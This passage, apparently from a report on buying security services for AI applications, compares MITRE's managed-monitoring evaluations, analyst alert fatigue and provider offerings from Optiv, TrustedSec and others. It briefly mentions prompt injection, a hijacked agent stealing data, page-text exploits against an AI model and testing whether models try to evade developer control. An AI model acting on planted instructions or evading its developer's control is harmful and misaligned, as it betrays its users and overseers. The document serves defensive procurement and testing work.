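Tests of AI applications find a larger share of serious flaws than tests in general, and clients fix a smaller share of them. Testers rated 32% of the findings from AI tests as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Clients had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, whereas a typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. At face value, a hundred findings from AI tests would leave about 20 serious flaws open, compared with about two for tests in general. The real gap is probably smaller, because the 86% describes a typical organisation rather than a type of test, and because AI findings tend to be newer, so clients have had less time to fix them. The AI resolution rate was only 21% a year earlier, which suggests that some of the problem was inexperience. Some of it may be permanent, because clients can't repair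 a model they rent.

Fixing findings quickly also matters more for AI. According to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve a high-risk finding. The retailer's supplier could replace the model in that time, leaving the engineers to repair a system that no longer behaves as the testers described.

### MITRE's tests of managed monitoring

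Buyers of ordinary MDR can consult a public test of several providers against the same attack, but buyers of AI monitoring have no equivalent. MITRE Engenuity, a subsidiary of the organisation behind ATT&CK, had tested security products for some years when it invited monitoring firms to take part. Vendors in the product tests knew beforehand which attacker MITRE would imitate, but MITRE Engenuity (2021) kept the attacker secret from the monitoring firms because it wanted to test their people as well as their tools. Customers had reason to want such a test, since in a survey cited by MITRE Engenuity (2022), 68% of respondents used an outside security service, yet 47% weren't confident in its staff or technology.

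Sixteen providers took part in the first round in 2022 and 11 in the second, whose results came out in June 2024. In the second round, MITRE Engenuity (2024) imitated two attackers: menuPass, a group that steals data quietly and is believed to work for the Chinese state, and a criminal using the BlackCat ransomware. The attack lasted five days. According to Sophos, one of the participants, it comprised 172 actions, but MITRE scored only the 43 it considered critical to the attack's success. An action counted as "reported" if the provider identified it and gave enough context. It counted as "actionable" if the report also covered who, what, when, where and why. The providers had to turn off their software's blocking functions, and MITRE didn't test how they would have responded.

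On average, the providers reported 80% of the 43 actions and gave actionable reports on 65%, or about 28, according to Bitdefender's *Key Insights From the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations for Managed Services* (2024). The mean time to detect was 42 minutes. CrowdStrike did best, reporting 98% of the actions with a mean time to detect of four minutes (CrowdStrike, 2024). These are good results against skilled attackers, but the firms had volunteered and knew roughly when the attack would come, so an ordinary client may get less. In the 2022 round, Atos missed the theft of a password file and listed this among its failures.

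The scores need careful reading. Holland (2024), in *Recovering from a MITRE hangover*, explains why Field Effect, the company he founded, scored only 61%. It deliberately doesn't monitor some of the activity that MITRE counted. It also lost points on wording. In one case its analysts told the client that an attacker had "compromised" the domain's passwords and explained how to respond, which would have been enough for the client to act, but MITRE wanted the analysts to say "exfiltrated" and name the file. Field Effect (2026) gives its mean time to detect as 11 minutes, so a provider can detect attacks much faster than average even when its coverage is well below average.

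MITRE doesn't rank the participants, so they publish their own comparisons. CrowdStrike, for example, announced that it was six to 11 times faster than "competitive vendors". If Field Effect's figure is right, CrowdStrike was less than three times faster than Field Effect, so the comparison must have left out at least one rival. Buyers should check the results on MITRE's own site.

The number of messages varied even more than the scores. The average provider sent 130 emails and 389 console alerts to the client in five days. Sophos sent 24 emails, while some providers sent more than 300. Many of the messages described a real attack, so these counts don't measure false positives, and Holland says that MITRE counted an alert twice when it went to both email and console. But a small company with one IT manager would still have struggled to read 300 emails in a working week during a ransomware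 attack.

The timing results help show how AI monitoring differs from ordinary monitoring. According to CrowdStrike, criminals in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first computer they broke into, though the fastest took about two. A provider that noticed after 42 minutes would often have had time to intervene. A hijacked AI agent needs only seconds to steal something, so even CrowdStrike's detection time of four minutes would be too slow to stop the first theft.

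None of the attacks in either round targeted an AI agent. Expel, Daylight and Cybanetix took part in neither round. CrowdStrike and Field Effect did take part, but their scores cover laptops, servers and accounts. MITRE doesn't appear to have published a newer round for services, so the 2024 figures also predate most of the AI that analysts now work with. Its latest round for products added cloud systems and continued to test for false alarms. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* welcomes those changes but reports lower participation than usual and says that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results. A round for AI monitoring would be worthwhile, and MITRE's project for replaying a prompt injection against a company chatbot would be an obvious starting point.

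### Why analysts dismiss so many alarms

A provider can detect an attack and still fail to protect the client. In 2013 attackers installed malware at Target, a US retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target had recently spent $1.6 million on a detection tool, which raised an alarm. The company's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

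*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines why analysts distrust alarms. The researchers surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres (SOCs) and then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of which belonged to managed providers. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and two disagreed. The samples are small, and the study reports analysts' views without measuring how often alarms are false.

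Its most useful finding is that "false positive" covers both false alarms, which have no security event behind them, and benign triggers, which are alarms that work as designed but have a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java on an old machine that the company has decided to keep. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. This may partly explain why *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) had found that analysts didn't consider false positives a serious problem, since people who mean different things by the term will give different answers.

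Buyers of AI monitoring need analysts who know their business, because even a more accurate detector will raise benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly flag unusual but harmless activity. For example, the retailer's agent might look up ten times as many orders as usual on the day of a courier strike, which would look like data theft to an analyst who hadn't heard about the strike. An MDR provider that has worked for the retailer for years is more likely to know, or at least to know whom to ring.

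Experience can also be hard to transfer. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which researchers showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked which ones indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct reason. The 83% is a rough figure from a small sample at one SOC, and its meaning depends on the mix of alarms. If most were false, someone who dismissed everything would score well and miss every attack. The poor explanations may be more important here. Analysts who judge familiar alarms well by feel could still struggle to interpret strange behaviour by an AI agent, because they have never seen one attacked.

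### Optiv, TrustedSec and the line between the markets

On 5 August 2026, one day after Expel launched its AI service, the US security provider Optiv renamed and expanded its MDR service. *Optiv Unveils Agentic Security Operations In Major Managed Service Expansion* (Alspach, 2026) describes three changes. AI agents now do more of the work alongside Optiv's staff. The service focuses more on finding and fixing weaknesses before an attack, which used to be a job for separate teams. Optiv has also added tools from Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, partly to protect the AI applications and agents that clients run in the cloud.

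Optiv therefore uses AI for security and sells security for AI under one name. Wiz's tools could plausibly find an agent with excessive permissions in the retailer's cloud account. It is less clear whether Optiv's analysts would recognise a planted instruction, and the executives gave Alspach no detection or false-alarm figures.

TrustedSec, a consultancy that runs penetration tests and red team exercises, announced on 8 October that it plans to use OpenAI's cybersecurity models in two forms, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. The models would help consultants review code, examine permissions and work out how several small weaknesses might be combined to reach an important system. TrustedSec says it will use the models only with the client's authorisation, check what they find and remain responsible for the results. It plans to evaluate each use before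 extending it.

TrustedSec plans to use AI to test ordinary systems, which doesn't make it an AI red team. But the work does bring ordinary consultancy closer to AI red teaming, because consultants who regularly direct a model and check its mistakes will learn a lot about how models fail. Some of that knowledge should help when a client asks them to attack one. The commitment on responsibility is also worth copying into a contract, since a firm that chose the model shouldn't blame it for missed flaws.

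Neither company says how many people it will need. AI will probably take over the routine work first, such as sorting alerts, reading configurations and drafting reports. More of the remaining work will require judgement, such as deciding what to test, confirming that a finding is real and knowing what it means for the client. Checking findings can take a lot of skilled staff time if the AI raises as many false reports as ARTEMIS did, though newer models may raise fewer. A provider could end up with fewer junior staff and the same number of senior ones. That would cut costs now, but the provider will eventually need new senior staff, and junior analysts mostly learn the job by closing routine alerts. In Alahmadi and colleagues' 2022 survey, 18 of the 20 respondents thought that the first analysis of an event needed a human, though far fewer might say so today.

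The boundary between ordinary consultancy and monitoring is also shifting. Optiv's monitoring service now includes some work that consultants used to do, although the company sold its consulting business in June. Black Hills Information Security has moved from penetration testing into monitoring because, it says, "It is rare for a third-party SOC to detect our attack activities." The firm sells a competing service and does not say how many SOCs it tested, but its claim is consistent with the variation in MITRE's results. A client who bought both services from Black Hills would get analysts who know how attackers work, but the penetration tests would no longer be an outside check on whether those analysts detect attacks.

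### Existing provider or separate specialist

The best argument for adding AI work to an existing contract is that most of an AI agent is ordinary software, running in a company the provider already knows. The MDR provider already has the login records, the contact numbers and the authority to disconnect machines. If a prompt injection leads to a stolen account, the same analyst can trace the whole attack without asking a second firm for its logs. The consultancy already has legal permission to test and knows which systems it mustn't touch. Using one provider also prevents two firms from blaming each other during an incident, and it costs less than starting again with a new one.

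A separate specialist, however, attacks AI systems every week, while the existing consultancy may do so twice a year. The specialist has seen many clients' agents fail and can tell a new attack from an old one that no longer works. A new firm also looks in different places, which mattered a great deal on the university network. It can also test the existing provider independently, whereas an MDR firm that assesses its own monitoring of the agent has a conflict of interest.

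The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli supports the case for ordinary security skills, because it exploited a conventional database flaw. If CodeWall's founder is right that McKinsey's outside testers had missed the flaw, McKinsey needed a different ordinary tester or a longer test more than it needed an AI specialist.

The test of Comet suggests that specialist skill matters, since the exploits depended on the text the assistant read on the page, but a general consultancy wrote them. The retailer should therefore ask its current consultancy which agents it has attacked, and how, before looking elsewhere. Microsoft's experience supports a mixture, since even its own experienced red team brings in outside specialists.

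The case for using an existing provider is clearest with CrowdStrike's search for unapproved AI, because a client that already runs Falcon has much of the necessary access in place. But a company that KPMG audits may have to hire a different firm for AI security services.

Expel's service is a reason to keep an existing provider if employees use Claude Enterprise, because the provider's analysts can compare Claude activity with the client's other records. That advantage mostly doesn't apply to an agent like the retailer's. Cybanetix covers agents that companies build, so switching might be worth the trouble if the retailer's current provider can't take the agent's logs.

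AI developers have a very strong case for hiring specialists. An ordinary consultancy could test whether a thief can reach a model's weights, but it has no practice in judging whether the model tries to evade its developer's control. Apollo Research does this work at OpenAI. An ordinary consultancy would also struggle to assemble thousands of attackers like those who compete in Gray Swan's Arena.

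The retailer could reasonably use both kinds of service. Its current consultancy could cover the ordinary software around the agent as part of the spring test, and a specialist could attack the agent itself. Its MDR provider could receive the agent's logs. If nobody warned the provider about the specialist's attacks, they would also test whether its analysts noticed them.
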